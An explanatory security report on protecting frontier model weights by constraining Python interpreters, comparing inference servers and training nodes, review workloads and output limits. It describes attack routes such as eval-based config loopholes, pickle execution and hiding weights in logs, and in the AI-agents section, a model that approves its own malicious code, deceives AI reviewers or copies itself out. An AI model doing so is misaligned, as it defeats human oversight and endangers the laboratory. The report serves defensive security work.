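Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) deals with interpreters more directly. It describes how to run a model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read, and gives the Python interpreter as an example of third-party software that may run there. A flaw in that software, or tampering in its supply chain, could let an attacker steal the model. The paper therefore advises developers to start from an empty system image, add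 only the libraries they need and audit those. But an attacker could also steal the model by getting an interpreter with no flaws to run a malicious script.

Other laboratories' published commitments were weaker when Nevo reviewed them in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The SL5 Task Force states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier laboratories does not reach SL5. Companies may do more than they publish, since RAND accepts that developers cannot responsibly disclose everything about their security.

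### How Python differs from PowerShell

Microsoft owns PowerShell, the policy system and Windows, so it could add a check to the interpreter and supply the function that the check calls. Python's developers provide hooks and leave enforcement to others, so a laboratory would have to build and maintain its own copy of Python. The laboratory's advantage over Microsoft is that it chooses everything on its own servers. CLIP OS showed that an organisation in this position can modify every interpreter on a system. The laboratory can also remove the interpreters it does not need.

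Administrators can still do much of their ordinary work in Constrained Language Mode by using cmdlets. Machine-learning code has no equivalent set of safe commands. A typical script calls large compiled libraries, manages memory and starts other processes, and a version of Python without those abilities could not train or run a model. A policy for Python therefore has to allow a script in full or block it.

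The two languages also differ in how much code their programs generate. Administrative scripts probably generate little, and PowerShell restricts that code. Some machine-learning libraries routinely write and compile new kernels (small programs for an accelerator) to suit the data they receive. Python programs may also use pickles to save models or pass objects between processes. A list of approved Python files doesn't cover these kernels or pickles.

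On a server with fixed code, a laboratory can compile and sign the kernels in advance and store the weights in a format that holds only numbers. It should not rely on the restricted spython program to make pickles safe because, as Dower explains, a program can replace the pickle method that spython blocks with its own version. The replacement raises no audit event unless the programmer adds one.

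How much work approval takes depends mainly on how often people edit the code. An organisation may sign an administrative script once and use it for years, but research code can change between one run and the next, and many versions are obsolete within a day.

### An inference server with fixed code

Suppose a server runs one finished model. A Python program loads the weights, passes each request to the accelerators and returns text. The laboratory releases a new version about once a month.

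The engineers build one system image that contains the program, its libraries and a restricted Python interpreter based on spython. They leave out the standard Python interpreter, command shells and development tools. They approve every Python file by its hash, sign the image and make it read-only. Python won't run any other script files, typed commands or piped code. To investigate a fault, engineers have to reproduce it on a machine without the weights.

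Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a further check that could tie the weights to this image. The laboratory encrypts the weights, and a separate service holds the key. When the server starts, its hardware computes hashes of the image and signs them. The service releases the key only if the hashes match the approved values. An attacker who adds a script to the image changes its hashes and does not get the key, even if Python's own checks have a flaw.

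However, the hashes describe only what the server loaded when it started, so they would not change if the approved program later passed an attacker's text to `exec`. The key service also has to be secure. If it belongs to a cloud provider, an attacker who takes over the laboratory's administrator account could edit the policy and obtain the key directly.

Python's audit log is also more useful when the server runs a fixed set of code. Python should compile nearly all of it shortly after startup, so a `compile` event three hours later would be worth investigating. The engineers would first have to identify any libraries that normally generate code that late.

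An attacker could smuggle out the weights by hiding pieces of them in log entries. RAND's SL4 limit applies to all continuous output, including network connections that carry logs. The laboratory can count the log towards that limit or keep it on a separate machine inside the protected area. RAND also suggests sending logs through one-way hardware to a network with no other connections. That prevents an attacker from editing old entries but does not stop data from leaving in new ones.

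This server may not need Python. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed program of this kind could serve many models and might not need frequent changes, so a laboratory could reasonably rewrite it in a compiled language and remove the interpreter. The rewrite would take a lot of work if the program relied on large Python libraries, and removing the interpreter would not fix flaws in the compiled code.

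### A training node with daily research changes

Suppose a group of machines trains the next model, and 100 researchers change the code every working day. One morning, a researcher changes how the program selects its data, and that afternoon changes the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

The laboratory can still make the operating system and standard libraries read-only, but the research code must arrive separately in signed packages. The machines also need writable disks for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An administrator can forbid execution from those disks, but a checkpoint stored as a pickle can still run code when Python loads it.

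The draft's ban on interactive coding would also rule out notebooks near the weights. In a notebook, a researcher runs a few lines of code, looks at the result and tries something else. It is hard to work this way if all code must be signed in advance.

The table covers the same five controls for both hosts. Thiergart and colleagues require the first two for Weight Enclaves, and Dower recommends the other three for Python on production machines. The table's assessments are inferences.

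| Control | Inference server | Training node | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| File approval | Practical, since the list changes about once a month | Requires constant review | Text that approved code generates or evaluates |
| No interactive use | Costs little | Ends notebook work near the weights | Code that arrives in a file, setting or request |
| Restricted entry point | The server needs only one way to start Python | Must work with many launch tools and options | Flaws in compiled libraries, and any other interpreter on the host |
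| Audit events sent off the host | New code after start-up is conspicuous | New code is routine, so an attack is harder to recognise | A theft that finishes before anyone reads the log |
| Read-only image | Covers the whole program | Covers the base system, but not research code or checkpoints | Code that exists only in memory |

None of the five controls helps if the malicious code is in an approved file. The training program has to read the weights, and one extra line could send them elsewhere. Only the reviewer could notice that line before it runs. Dower describes how intruders could get their code into production without special privileges, by taking over a developer's machine and waiting for the normal release process to deploy it.

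### How much work would approval take?

The estimate below uses invented numbers to compare the two hosts. It assumes that two people review every change, as RAND requires for sensitive code at SL3 and above, and that a full-time reviewer spends 150 hours a month on reviews.

| Illustrative figure | Inference server | Training nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 20 | 6,300 (100 researchers, 3 changes a day, 21 days) |
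| Time each reviewer spends on a change | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Total review time a month | 40 hours | 3,150 hours |
| Full-time reviewers needed | About 0.3 | 21 |

The inference server would take up part of one person's job, while the training nodes would need one reviewer for every five researchers. Even that may be too few, because fifteen minutes is very little time to find a deliberately hidden theft.

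The laboratory could reduce the review load by separating settings from code. If 80% of the research changes altered only numbers that an approved program accepts as data, 1,260 changes a month would need review, and about four reviewers could handle them. This would probably save more work than a better signing system, because signing is easy to automate but someone still has to read the changes.

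These figures exclude the first review of existing code. At 200 lines an hour, one million lines would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years for one person. Nevo reports that leading laboratories can have up to billions of lines. No laboratory could review that much code by hand, so it is more practical to keep most of it away from the weights.

The wait for review may matter more to researchers than the reviewers' salaries. At SL4, RAND recommends at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that gives access to the weights, so that several people have a chance to block it. If a laboratory applied the same delay to every experiment, a script that needed five corrections would take five days to get working.

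### When an approved program accepts code as configuration

An approved script can defeat file approval by running code that it reads from a file the policy treats as data. Suppose the laboratory has approved train.py, which reads a settings file. One setting is a line of Python that defines the loss function, so that researchers can try new ones without editing the script. The script passes that line to `eval`, so anyone who can edit the settings file can run whatever code they like.

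The weakness resembles that of msbuild.exe, except that a laboratory can redesign its own launcher. It could limit the settings file to numbers and names from a fixed list, with each name referring to a function in an approved file. It could also use an audit hook to stop Python from compiling text from anywhere other than approved files, provided the program's libraries do not need to generate code.

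Settings may be dangerous even if they cannot run general code. According to RAND, an engineer could easily extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any loss function and returns the result. Reviewers therefore have to ask what someone could learn by changing a setting thousands of times.

### The cost to research

The strictest controls would slow the laboratory's main work. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Nevo adds a commercial reason to resist such measures. A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that do not, and it would bear only part of the harm from a theft.

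Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the burden by controlling where code runs. Researchers can prototype with code that has not passed full human review, on confined machines with limited privileges outside the Weight Enclave. Only work that needs direct access to the protected weights has to meet the enclave's rules. A researcher could test a new loss function on a small, less sensitive model and submit it for approval once it worked. In the earlier example, this would avoid most of the five delays, though some faults appear only at full scale.

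Another option is to keep the researcher's Python and the weights on different machines. For fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with further training, RAND suggests two fixed functions. One runs the model on numbers that represent an input and returns the result. The other takes information about the error in that result and works backwards to calculate how the input affected the error. Trusted researchers could write any scripts they liked around these functions without reading the weights. The machine holding the weights would then resemble the fixed inference server, and file approval would suit it much better.

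Some interpretability research involves examining the weights with code that nobody could specify in advance. RAND allows this in an isolated room at SL3, but Thiergart and colleagues place the same research in Weight Enclaves, where all code needs prior approval. Their draft lists several ways to reduce the data that leaves an enclave, but none that would let a researcher write and run new code inside one without waiting for approval, so this kind of work seems likely to be hindered most.

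### Code written by AI agents

AI agents can write and revise scripts much faster than people can read them. If agents raised the number of changes in the example tenfold, the training nodes would need 210 full-time reviewers. A laboratory would be under great pressure to let another AI system approve the code.

Anthropic already uses its Claude model to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and requires additional reviews for some other changes. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker can write code to deceive an AI reviewer, and they consider reliable detection of such content an unsolved research problem. Automatic analysis without AI is not an adequate substitute, and Dower advises against relying on it to verify untrusted code.

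The danger is greater if the same model writes and reviews the code, because it may miss its own mistakes or, if it has harmful aims, approve its own malicious code. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory as a kind of insider threat, but they leave specific measures against it to later versions.

Their current answer is to run experiments written by a protected model outside the Weight Enclave, in a confined machine elsewhere on the network. If code written by an AI agent has to enter the enclave, it needs the same testing and signature as any other code. The Windows precedent suggests that the agent should also have no access to the signing key. Otherwise it could approve its own scripts, and the signature would show only where the code came from.

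AI review could still help human reviewers by finding mistakes and pointing out suspicious lines. But if nobody reads the other lines, code would be approved whenever the AI reviewer failed to flag it, which is closer to how AMSI works than to application control.

### Controls that do not trust Python

Like AMSI, Python's internal checks run in the same process as the code they are meant to control. The laboratory therefore also needs controls that still work after an attacker takes over that process.

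Isolation can protect the weights from code on other machines. If an AI-written experiment runs in a virtual machine without the weights, it can run any Python code and still have no model to steal. Isolation does not help with a program that needs the weights, because both have to be in the same environment. The main remaining defence is then to restrict what can leave that environment.

The size of a frontier model makes such a restriction useful. A model of one terabyte (TB) would take about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which gives a defender little time to read an audit log. RAND's example of an SL4 limit allows yearly output of 5% of the weights' size, or 50 gigabytes (GB) for this model, so a full copy would take 20 years. A thief might need to copy less data, by reducing the precision of the numbers or taking only part of the model, so RAND recommends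 assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller. Copying a tenth of the data would still take two years, which leaves time to discover the theft.

The limit has to apply to the total output across all accounts. RAND also suggests, for SL3, that each approved researcher could receive 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 50 GB a month and have the effective 100 GB in two months. RAND separately gives an example of a total limit of less than 1% of the weights a year. That limit would prevent this, but the researchers could not all use their full quotas on a 1 TB model.

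A public service needs far more output. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens (the word fragments a model produces), which might support ten simultaneous conversations. Larger models would permit more, but not enough for a company with millions of users. The experts RAND consulted disagreed fiercely about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that need not obstruct legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely damaging to that work.

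Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a laboratory that uses its best models for its own research. They suggest processing results inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. They acknowledge that the method fails if the necessary output is not much smaller than the model. A public inference server may therefore have to depend more on its fixed code, signed image and hardware protection than a training node does, but Python is also easier to control on the inference server.

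Limits on outgoing data don't stop a malicious script from sabotaging a model by altering its weights, or by changing the training data so that the model later behaves badly in certain situations. The script could also steal a description of the model's architecture, which RAND notes is much smaller than the weights. A laboratory that cares about these risks has a reason to approve its Python files even if its outgoing connections are slow enough to protect the weights.
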